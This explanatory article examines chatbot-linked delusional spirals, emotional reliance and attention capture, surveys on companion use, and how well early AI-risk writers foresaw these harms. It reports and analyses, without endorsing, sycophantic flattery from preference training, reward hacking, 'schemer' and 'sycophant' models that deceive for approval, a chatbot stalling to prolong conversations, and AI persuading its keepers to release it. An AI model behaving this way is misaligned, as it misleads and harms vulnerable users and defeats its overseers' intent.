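# Psychosis-like episodes, romantic companions and attention capture: chatbot harms that early AI-risk writers did not foresee

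## What are these harms, and how did they come to notice?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model, which writes replies using statistical patterns learned from a vast quantity of text. Since 2025, doctors, journalists, courts and the companies themselves have recorded psychological harm among users. Some developed delusions during long conversations, some formed attachments that crowded out other people, and some lost control of the time they spent. How far chatbots cause these harms is still disputed. People have written about the risks of advanced AI since about 2000, but mostly about far larger catastrophes, which raises the question of who, if anyone, foresaw these smaller and stranger harms.

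### Three harms that overlap

The press calls the first of these harms "AI psychosis". A typical account, published in Rolling Stone in May 2025, concerns a mechanic who had started using ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the risk of human extinction from AI, reports that he read in the program's replies that he was "the spark bearer", that he had brought it to life, and that he was fighting in a war between darkness and light. A magazine story cannot establish what clinical condition he had, if any.

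The second harm is emotional reliance on companion chatbots, meaning an attachment strong enough to displace people, duties or well-being. People use these chatbots as a friend or partner. Some are dedicated apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, and others are general assistants that users have come to treat that way. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a survey of American adults who use AI for social or personal purposes. Of those surveyed, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 9% had used one for romantic chat. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on AI to meet their social needs and reported no injury. Cases like this make the harm hard to identify, because emotional reliance grows out of something that many users value.

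Attention capture is design or training that holds users longer than they would choose on reflection. Everyday cases look harmless. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, interviewed a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be okay. An observer cannot easily tell whether such a habit comes from the boy's worry or is fed by the product, so pollsters ask about impressions and dependence. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users had the impression that their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 20% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, would find it hard to go a month without it. That answer covers homework help as well as conversation, and people can find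 it hard to give up a tool simply because it is useful.

These harms overlap. A person in love with a chatbot may come to believe that it loves them back, and *If Anyone Builds It* lists romantic delusions as a recurrent type, alongside messianic missions and the belief that the AI is a person or a god. Futurism, an online magazine, described a father of two who called ChatGPT "Mama" and posted about being the messiah of a new AI religion; his bond and his delusion had developed together. Either one brings the user back for more hours of conversation, in which a belief or a bond can deepen. In *Technological folie à deux* (2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, who are psychiatrists and AI researchers, regard the user's sense of a personal connection as a key factor in the reported crises, though they grant that causes are hard to infer from anecdotes.

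### What psychiatrists call the episodes

A delusion is a fixed false belief that does not yield to evidence and is not shared by the person's culture. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, involving delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing what is not there) or disordered thought. Mania is a disturbance of mood and energy. For days or weeks the person sleeps little, thinks and talks fast, feels unusually powerful or irritable, and may spend or act recklessly. Severe mania can also cause delusions, typically grandiose ones, so a man who says after four sleepless nights that he has solved physics might have either condition.

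Not every odd conviction reaches that level. A psychiatry resident, commenting on the essay *Folie a Machine* on the internet forum LessWrong, pointed to the term "over-valued idea" for a belief between the normal and the delusional that a person holds deeply and out of proportion to the evidence. The resident added that the people in the usual stories were not the sort of patients one expects to see in an emergency room.

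"AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis, and psychiatrists have a reason not to make it one, because the phrase implies that the AI caused the psychosis. Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who treated a woman convinced that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself, prefer "AI-associated psychosis". One of them, Karthik Sarma, told López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that chatbot use and psychosis could be connected in three ways. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, just as one of Sarma's patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania. Chatbot use may also set off psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it, as lack of sleep or some drugs can. Finally, it may bring an illness on sooner, or make it worse, in someone already predisposed.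 All three would look much the same to a relative reading the patient's chats.

Dohnány and colleagues liken some chatbot conversations to *folie à deux*, an older term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In these conversations, the user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, and the replies strengthen the beliefs. They do not claim that the chatbot believes anything. A delusional spiral is a long exchange of this kind in which the user's false belief hardens. The broadest label, "psychosis-like episode", covers delusional beliefs that arise or grow during intense chatbot use, whether or not a doctor has made a diagnosis.

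### How a chatbot produces its next reply

A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. The pick is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Many chatbots can also search the web and add the results to the text, but the process itself doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a false statement can sound as fluent and confident as a true one.

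Developers train the model in two stages. First they train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, after which it imitates text well but converses poorly. The second stage is preference training, known technically as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score sample replies, and the developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers often use a second model, fitted to the human scores, for much of the scoring. Raters mark down harmful content, as the developers intend, but they also enjoy being told they are right. Dohnány and colleagues trace sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, to this preference.

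Each time the user sends a message, the program feeds the model the conversation so far, up to a length limit, along with standing instructions from the company, called the system prompt. This text is the model's only record of the conversation, since its internal numbers do not change during the exchange and it keeps no memory between replies. A claim the user made in the third message is still part of the input at the fortieth, as is every earlier reply that endorsed it. The model continues in the tone and role that the text has established.

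In August 2025, the New York Times examined the case of Allan Brooks, who had become delusional during exchanges with a chatbot. He recovered partly by putting its claims to a second chatbot, which had none of that conversation history and dismissed them as ungrounded. According to If Anyone Builds It, the reporters then tested the second chatbot and found that it could fail in the same way.

Some chatbots have a memory feature that saves notes about the user, or searches old chats, and inserts what seems relevant into the input of a new conversation. Users do not have to explain their job or allergies again, but a pet name, a grievance or a supposed discovery from last month can also turn up unprompted. A user who does not know how it got there may take it for independent confirmation.

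### From companion apps to the clinic

People grew attached to chatbots as early as ELIZA in the 1960s, and companion apps were on the market before ChatGPT. The current concern about these harms developed over about five years.

- **Late 2021:** Researchers collect data from students who use Replika, a companion app.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- **2023:** BBC News reports on a man who wanted to kill the Queen and whom a chatbot had encouraged, a case that Dohnány and colleagues cite.
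- **2024:** A mother sues Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot led her son to kill himself.
- **25 April 2025:** OpenAI updates GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complain of flattery.
- **Late April 2025:** A Reddit user starts the thread "Chatgpt induced psychosis", about a partner's delusions; it draws over 1,500 replies.
- **May and June 2025:** Rolling Stone, then Futurism, publish accounts from users and families.
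- **August 2025:** The New York Times reconstructs the Brooks case; the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide bring a case against OpenAI.
- **November 2025:** Character.AI bans open-ended chat for minors after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides, as Robb, a researcher on teenagers' use of companions, notes.
- **January 2026:** UCSF (2026) publicises its doctors' report on the bereaved woman, probably the first clinically described case in a peer-reviewed journal.
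- **March 2026:** Dohnány and colleagues publish their account of how such beliefs might build up.

Relatives, reporters and lawyers described these harms before the clinical journals did. Much of the early record therefore consists of accounts from people with a grievance, news stories written to a deadline, and allegations that no court had yet tested. *If Anyone Builds It* found little overlap between the individuals in the various press reports, so the reports were not all repeating one story.

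### How many people use chatbots, and how many use them for company

The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had one billion monthly users by June 2026 (Tech Newsday, *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*). Detailed figures come mainly from the United States. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, though Pew had changed the wording of its question.

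Teenagers use chatbots more. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily, as Courthouse News reported. Use is nearly as common among younger children, even though the most popular services set a minimum age of 13. In Common Sense Media's survey of March 2026, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), a second survey that Common Sense Media published in October, gives a lower figure for the same ages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

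Estimates of companion use vary much more widely, because pollsters count different things. Pew Research Center asked adults directly about companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The Elon researchers counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including personal advice, romantic chat and amusement. Common Sense Media asked teenagers about "AI companions" and told them that ChatGPT or Claude could count if they used it as one (*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 2025).

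| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven social or personal uses | 27% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
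| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US AI users, 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |

The adult figures are more consistent than they seem. Two thirds of Elon's companion users had used AI to entertain themselves, and only 20% had turned to it when lonely. That is about 5% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship. By the same arithmetic, roughly 2% of adult internet users had used AI for romantic chat. Most of this happens outside the dedicated apps. In the past six months, 83% of Elon's group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. Use for companionship also varies widely with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts it at 7% among adults under 30 and 1% among people of 65 and over.

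The range for teenagers is harder to narrow. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed some 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two thirds use chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. In Chatterjee's broadcast on the same survey, 58% used them for schoolwork and a similar number when sad, stressed or lonely. These accounts cannot both be right, because the pupils who use chatbots for both purposes cannot outnumber those who use them for schoolwork. Even the lower figure is several times Pew's 12%, which comes from a survey about a year older with a narrower question. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the difference is due to growth and how much to wording.

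## What did early writers on AI risk predict?

Writers on catastrophic risk from advanced AI issued many warnings between about 2000 and 2022, and a generous reader can fit some of them to almost any later harm. A warning that a new drug may have side effects is nearly always correct, but doctors can't learn from it what to look for. A useful forecast can be right about the cause, the kind of harm, the people harmed, and the date or size. Someone who had fully foreseen the cases of 2025 would have written years earlier that, soon after going on sale, chatbots trained to please would confirm delusions and deepen attachments among ordinary customers, often enough to occupy clinics and courts.

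On this test, a hit means the author described the phenomenon plainly enough for a reader at the time to look for it. A partial hit means the author mentioned it in passing or did not regard it as harmful. Anyone scoring old texts already knows what happened and will tend to read it into them, so a passage that needs much interpretation counts as a partial hit at best.

The best-known early works on AI risk are unlikely to contain predictions of these harms, because they concern human survival and machines far more capable than people. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Three other texts come closer because they are about systems that companies might soon sell. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems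 about accidents in machine learning. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) is about whether AI might become good at changing minds well before it could match people at everything else. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an imaginary history of the years 2022 to 2026.

### The cause

These writers were most accurate about the cause of the harms. They argued in general terms that a system can do harm by pursuing a badly chosen objective too well. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to assess a compact version of this argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will often set the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about some of those. Because the objective places no limits on these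 variables, the system will change them by a large amount for even a tiny gain in the objective.

If the people who score a chatbot's replies reward warmth and confidence but can't check whether the replies are true, training will make the replies warmer and more confident whether or not they are true. Russell himself applied the argument to social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He pointed out that a program that selects posts to win clicks can get more of them by changing its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict.

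Amodei and colleagues gave engineers terms for such failures. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. They illustrated this with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision. They also cited Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A designer might notice that the robot uses more bleach the more it cleans, and so reward it for using bleach. The robot might then pour bleach down the drain.

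The discussion of "scalable oversight" in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" applies more directly to chatbots. The designer of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after studying the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designer uses a quicker signal, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. Preference training has the same weakness, because the people who score a chatbot's replies judge how a reply reads and do not see how it affects a user's beliefs over the following month. The paper also notes that when a human is part of the reward process, a system may gain reward by coercing or harming that human.

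Barnes applied this reasoning to conversation. Even if nobody sets out to build a persuasive machine, she argued, companies may train on "naive customer feedback", and their systems will then tend to "tell people what they want to hear" and reinforce what they already believe. She was describing sycophancy more than three years before users of GPT-4o complained of it, and she advised developers not to train on such feedback. She also explained why machine learning would suit persuasion: developers can learn within minutes or hours whether an attempt has worked, and examples are cheap. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people earning $20 an hour. In the same year Ajeya Cotra, another analyst of AI risk, divided the models that training might produce into saints, sycophants and schemers. Her sycophants pursue people's approval even when that means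 deceiving them.

In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2024, a company rewards a chatbot for the average length of its conversations, and the chatbot starts stalling to prolong them. The company notices and adjusts the reward. Kokotajlo identified a plausible cause of attention capture but assumed that such faults would be obvious and easy to fix.

In Kokotajlo's account of 2026, users ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day, and training shapes the answers towards whatever users like. Some companies try to stop their chatbots from claiming feelings, but this makes the product boring, and users find ways round the restriction. A few users sincerely believe that the chatbots are persons. Kokotajlo was interested mainly in the politics. In his story, the chatbots complain of an unjust system, and excerpts spread online. Still, he described users rewarding a chatbot for seeming to have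 an inner life, which is close to what a psychiatrist would want to know about a patient who believes that ChatGPT has become conscious.

### The kind of harm

These writers understood the cause well but did not foresee the harm. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only give people a recommendation, "such as speech systems", usually have limited potential to cause harm. They contrasted them with machines that control industrial processes, where people cannot always correct or oversee what happens. Their view is sensible for a program that mishears an address, but it assumes that a person with sound judgement will assess the output before acting on it, and a delusional spiral impairs that judgement.

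*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the original paper's categories with real cases to find what such schemes leave out. One likely omission is a user's state of mind, which is not a stage of design.

Barnes expected very persuasive AI to harm society as a whole. Ideologies lose followers and change as they pass from parents to children, and she thought such AI might remove both checks. Groups that spread their beliefs aggressively would then do better than groups with truer beliefs. At worst, the world might divide into ideological blocs that could no longer cooperate, or settle into lasting authoritarian rule.

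She also discussed delusions when considering how firmly a machine could convince somebody. She pointed out that neurological conditions, brain damage and drugs can leave people certain of things despite overwhelming evidence against them. Some patients believe that they do not exist, or that impostors have replaced their family. She thought it much harder to implant a belief of one's choosing than to produce one of these "natural" delusions. But she wondered whether beliefs about whom to trust might be close to the natural kind, and whether that was part of how cults work. Sycophancy and delusion therefore both appear in a single 2021 document, but she used delusion to show how far persuasion might go rather than to discuss the harm to the deluded person.

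The later years of Kokotajlo's story are mostly about propaganda. Political campaigns fine-tune models to shift opinion, chatbots nudge users towards approved views, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. The story treats friendship with a chatbot as a little ridiculous at worst, and nobody in it loses touch with reality, enters hospital or dies because of a conversation. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander admired the story's accuracy but said the predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment added after ChatGPT's release that he had become a bit less concerned about propaganda. Meanwhile, chatbot friendships, which he had treated as a stereotype, were already causing harm.

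### The people harmed

One old worry about persuasion is that an AI system with plans of its own could talk its operators into releasing it or giving it more resources. People have acted this out in role-plays called AI box experiments, which Barnes mentions as possible evidence of how persuasive a determined speaker can be. She was more concerned that a government or movement would use AI to spread its views, and she expected the Chinese Communist Party and Russia to try.

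Both of these persuaders have a plan, but the 2025 cases show no sign of one. No company or political party had a use for a mechanic's belief that he was the spark bearer. When a user and a chatbot reinforce each other, as Dohnány and colleagues describe, such a belief can form without anyone having chosen it in advance. The victims were using an ordinary product in ways its makers allowed.

This difference affects which defences would have worked. Barnes suggested tools that would let people verify that they were talking to a human, but these would not help a man who already knows he is talking to ChatGPT. She also suggested building systems to flag manipulative content, which might have worked if they could detect manipulation that nobody intended. Her proposals that developers avoid naive feedback and that people not spend too much time with AI fit the later cases well.

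She had good reasons to doubt that AI would sway people quickly. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so there should be few easy ways to do it. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, but their time is limited, while a chatbot's is not. This part of her argument has held up, because the reported delusions grew over long conversations rather than after a single clever message.

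But Barnes defined success by whether about half of the people who tried a system would come to trust it above other sources or form a bond with it. A harm can affect far fewer people and still be serious. As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot with a billion monthly users made one in 10,000 of them psychotic, that would be 100,000 people, yet a trial with a few hundred volunteers would probably include no cases. Writers who thought about the typical user, or about society as a whole, would have had difficulty noticing a harm that might be concentrated in a small minority, some of them predisposed to it.

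Kokotajlo did describe an individual user. In his forecast for 2024, many people picture the chatbot user as a "naive basement-dweller" who has no other friend and believes that the program is conscious. He adds that this stereotype has some basis in fact. Isolation and a belief in the chatbot's inner life both appear in the later reports, but the stereotype is too narrow. The press accounts of 2025 include a working mechanic and a father of two, and the lawsuits concern teenagers. A parent or doctor with the stereotype in mind would have overlooked most of these people.

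### Dates and numbers

Kokotajlo deliberately made his forecast specific. He liked the stories of AI catastrophe by Paul Christiano, who wrote "What failure looks like" (2019), but observed that they gave no dates, durations or numbers. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that treated the first as settled, and so on. He expected reality to diverge quickly from his forecast, and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed one from 2021 that had done better.

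He predicted that in 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, mostly for help with tasks. Most would also have a few open-ended conversations for fun, and many would start treating chatbots as friends. The order of magnitude is right, given the estimate of a billion monthly users for ChatGPT alone. The prediction about friendship is harder to check because he didn't say how many people he meant by "many". The survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center implies that about 8% of American adult internet users, or millions of people, consider a chatbot a friend.

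Part of this forecast extrapolated from chatbots that already existed. The day after posting the essay, Kokotajlo added a note that he had just learned of the Chinese chatbot market, which already had ten million active users and was worth $420 million a year. Replika was also on sale, and Barnes used it and ELIZA to show how readily people attribute feelings to weak programs. Since people were already befriending chatbots in 2021, it was harder to predict what would happen when far better ones reached a large share of the public.

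Barnes estimated a 30% chance that, with roughly $100 million of extra effort, it would be technically possible to build a companion bot at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She defined a companion bot as a persona tailored to one person, with an even chance that after some months the person would feel a bond with it and be influenced by it as if by a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner. She also gave a 30% chance to an assistant that people relied on to filter their information, and 15% to a system that could win the trust of half its listeners. She called these numbers "very made-up". She expected the underlying technology, such as fluent conversation and lifelike avatars, to be well developed in about five years, around 2026.

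That was good timing, but the percentages are hard to score because they depend on the date of a later event and concern what a developer could build if it tried. The survey of companion users can't settle the matter either, since those people had chosen to use AI in this way, whereas she asked what would happen to anyone given a tailored persona. She was clearer about the size of the problem, judging persuasion as a whole to be perhaps a tenth as serious as the standard scenarios in which AI escapes human control. She also remarked that fears about persuasion tend to get overblown.

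| Text | Cause | Kind of harm | People harmed | Date or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hit: cheap signals of user happiness mislead training | Miss: speech systems seen as low-risk | Partial: people who supply the reward | Miss: a research agenda without a timetable |
| Barnes, 2021 | Hit: customer feedback rewards telling people what they want to hear | Partial: emotional bonds, but mainly ideological conflict | Partial: users of companions, thought of as typical citizens | Partial: five to ten years, for the technology only |
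| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Partial: reward for long conversations, soon corrected | Partial: chatbots as friends, without serious injury | Partial: isolated users, as a stereotype | Partial: right about use by 2026, no figure for harm |

The predictions that came true were all about the cause of these harms. A reader in late 2021 who combined Barnes's mechanism with Kokotajlo's timetable could have expected flattering companions to be in wide use by about 2026. Emotional reliance follows fairly directly from that, and attention capture almost as directly. Predicting psychosis required a further step, from how chatbots affect the opinions of healthy people to how they affect the course of an illness. Psychiatrists were better equipped to take that step, and some had published warnings of their own.

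### What AI researchers worried about in 2023

In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's public release, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Most did not specialise in catastrophic risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,345 of the respondents rated eleven scenarios by how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years.

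Respondents were most likely to think "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about the spread of false information, for example by deepfakes (86%). Next came manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%) and worsening economic inequality (71%). These are all harms to the public at large. Only one other scenario concerned more than half of respondents this much, and the remaining five each concerned more than 30%.

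Grace and colleagues point out that these figures do not show whether respondents called a scenario concerning because they thought it likely or because it would be disastrous. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the paper by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups had responded at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely but does not rule it out.

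Of the same researchers, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% that some would often behave in ways that surprise people. More than half said Russell's argument about objectives described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. These answers show that the general form of the cause was widely accepted by the time of the survey, but they score little better on the four-part test than the warning about side effects.

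In *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), the AI-risk writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the surveyed researchers' worries were "in all the wrong places". He thought it absurd that they put deepfakes at the top while giving a serious chance to human extinction. He thought the biggest concern should probably have been "other", because the listed scenarios left so much out. That criticism was fair, and the events of 2025 support it in a way he may not have had in mind. But he was thinking of machines that could do every human task better than people, and he wanted the researchers to worry more about catastrophe. Someone who took his advice would have looked even further away from the private conversations of individual users.

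### Did Asimov see it coming?

In 2021, Barnes described, in nearly these words, an AI that is dangerous because it tells you exactly what you want to hear. Others have argued that Isaac Asimov described one eighty years before her. Some people who follow AI risk have concluded that practically nobody did, in fiction or in forecasting, but that goes too far as a claim about the whole literature. The danger seems obvious in hindsight, since dictators are known to lose touch with reality when nobody dares contradict them, and a flattering chatbot could put anyone in that position.

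In Asimov's short story "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault gives a robot called Herbie the ability to read minds. Herbie must not harm people. Because it can perceive their hurt feelings, it counts disappointment as harm and tells everyone what they hope to hear. It assures the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and lets a mathematician believe he is about to become director. Both act on these false beliefs, and Calvin is humiliated when she learns the truth.

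Asimov got a good deal right. The flattery comes from a rule intended to protect people, the victims are intelligent adults, and one of the false beliefs is romantic. But Herbie lies to spare people pain, whereas a chatbot flatters because raters preferred flattering replies. Asimov's characters are also not deluded in the psychiatric sense, because Calvin and the mathematician can do what a person with a delusion cannot, which is stop believing the robot once they compare its claims with the facts.

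## Who did give warning, and how exact was it?

Several people outside the early AI-risk community worried about how users would respond to humanlike machines, some of them decades before that community existed. Most had an advantage over the forecasters because they had watched people use real products. On the same four-part test (cause, kind of harm, people harmed, and date or size), they were generally more accurate than the forecasters about the kind of harm and less accurate about the cause.

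### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966 to study conversation between people and machines. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program searched each sentence for keywords and applied the rules attached to them. If a user typed that ELIZA seemed to hate them, a rule split the sentence around the pronouns, swapped "you" and "me", and put the rest into a template that asked what made the user think so. If the program found no keyword, it prompted the user to go on or returned to something they had mentioned earlier. It had no store of facts about the world, and nobody had trained it on users' ratings.

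ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so most of the intelligence they saw in its replies came from their own interpretation.

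Weizenbaum described how people behaved with ELIZA in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's conversations with it for study, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on the book, lists two more reactions that shocked him: therapists proposed automated therapy, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

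Weizenbaum concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". By "delusional" he meant that people credited the program with an understanding it lacked. A psychiatrist would not call that a delusion, and his secretary knew that it was a program. His evidence was what he had seen and heard around his laboratory and in the response to his paper. He did not count cases, examine anyone clinically or follow users over time. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, and others have recently reposted the sentence, which out of context reads like a forecast of "AI psychosis".

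The book comes closer to describing attention capture in a chapter on compulsive programmers, who worked at their consoles for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch and neglected food and sleep. Weizenbaum compared them to gamblers. He thought they were hooked on their power over a machine that carried out their commands, which is different from being hooked by a product built to keep its users talking.

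### The dispute over robot companions

By the late 1990s, shops were selling toys that appeared to want affection, such as the Tamagotchi, a digital pet on a keyring that "died" if neglected, and Sony's robot dog, AIBO. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, spent years observing and interviewing children and old people who used such toys, and reported the results in *Alone Together* (2011). She found that people become attached to what they look after, even when they know it is a machine. In one nursing home, a 72-year-old woman who was sad about a break with her son stroked a robotic seal and comforted it as if it were sad. A graduate student told Turkle that she would trade her boyfriend for a sophisticated robot if it behaved as though it cared about her.

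Turkle plainly described emotional reliance well before ChatGPT. She feared that people would come to prefer companions that made no demands, and would lose the patience that friends and relatives require. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of humanlike AI, still cites her on the risk that a predictable conversation partner will displace human relationships. Turkle's interviews show in detail how people felt, but they can't establish how common those feelings were or whether the machines made anyone lonelier.

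The philosopher Robert Sparrow had made a stricter argument in "The March of the Robot Dogs" (2002). He argued that an owner benefits much from a robot pet only by believing, at some level, that it returns their affection. Because that belief is false and, in his view, people have a duty to see the world as it is, he thought it wrong to build robots that encourage the mistake. But owners may not need to believe this to benefit. A reader can weep over a character in a novel without thinking that the character exists, and Turkle's subjects often seemed to respond in that way. Sparrow's objection is also moral and would stand even if every owner were happy, so it offers little help in predicting who will come to harm.

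Matthias Scheutz, who builds robots, was more concerned with exploitation. In an essay on the dangers of one-sided emotional bonds, he argued that people become attached even to robots that nobody designed as companions. Some owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, named it and felt grateful to it. The robot feels nothing in return, and its manufacturer could use the owner's affection, for instance by having the robot recommend products. Scheutz saw that the manufacturer has its own interests, which is also true of companies that make chatbots.

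David Levy, an expert on computer chess, looked at similar evidence and largely agreed with Turkle about what people would do, but he thought it would be good for them. In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), he argued that people who love pets and grieve for a Tamagotchi will also love robots, and he predicted marriages between humans and robots by about 2050. He expected robot partners to adapt to their owners' tastes and to bring happiness to people who had nobody else. Levy was right that ordinary adults would want romance with machines, but he was too cautious about the date because he assumed they would want the machines to have bodies. Text has been enough for the people who now use chatbots for romance.

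### Warnings from researchers on language models

The best-known critique of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, explains in general terms why chatbots are convincing. Readers automatically look for a mind and an intention behind fluent text, so they find meaning in words that a program has assembled from statistical patterns. The paper warns mostly of public harms that follow from this. It cites research showing that GPT-3, an early large model, could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and points out that extremists might fill message boards with such text to win recruits. It does not consider a user who becomes convinced of a conspiracy in private conversation with the model.

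Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, came closer in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). The paper sorted 21 risks into six areas, one of which covered harms to people who trust a conversational model too much or treat it as human. That area included "overreliance or unsafe use", and the discussion mentioned companionship agents and psychological vulnerabilities that a conversation might trigger. Under misinformation, the paper added that a model that endorses a harmful act may move a user to commit it. An engineer who read this in 2021 would have known which kinds of risk to examine but not what specific harm to expect, since over-reliance could mean anything from trusting a wrong recipe to giving up one's friends.

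In 2022, a Google engineer declared that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, had become conscious. His conviction showed that technical knowledge does not reliably protect people from this impression. Fortune (2023) recalled his case the following March in an essay by a philosopher who thought people's readiness to see chatbots as human was itself a danger. In September 2023, soon after ChatGPT gained a voice, OpenAI's head of safety posted about a "quite emotional, personal conversation" she had just had with it about stress. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* retells the episode and likens it to what happened with ELIZA.

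*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024), a much longer DeepMind study published that April, identified trust and emotional attachment as the two mechanisms most likely to cause harm as assistants spread. It listed design features that encourage people to see an assistant as human, including expressions of dependence such as "I feel lonely when you're not around". Gabriel and colleagues wrote that emotional attachment gives the AI and its makers considerable influence over a user's beliefs and psychological state. They thought that seeing an assistant as human was unlikely to do harm in isolation but could lead to other harms. Companion apps already had millions of users by then, so the study was partly a report of existing problems and deserves less credit as a forecast.

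Four months later, OpenAI published a warning about its own product. The system card for GPT-4o, which describes the model's tests and known risks, has a passage on emotional reliance. During early testing, some people had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI called this language apparently benign but said it needed to study the longer-term effects. It added that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships, and that a model that remembered personal details might make people dependent on it. The passage is accurate about emotional reliance but does not discuss delusions. OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, eight months after the card.

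### Østergaard's editorial

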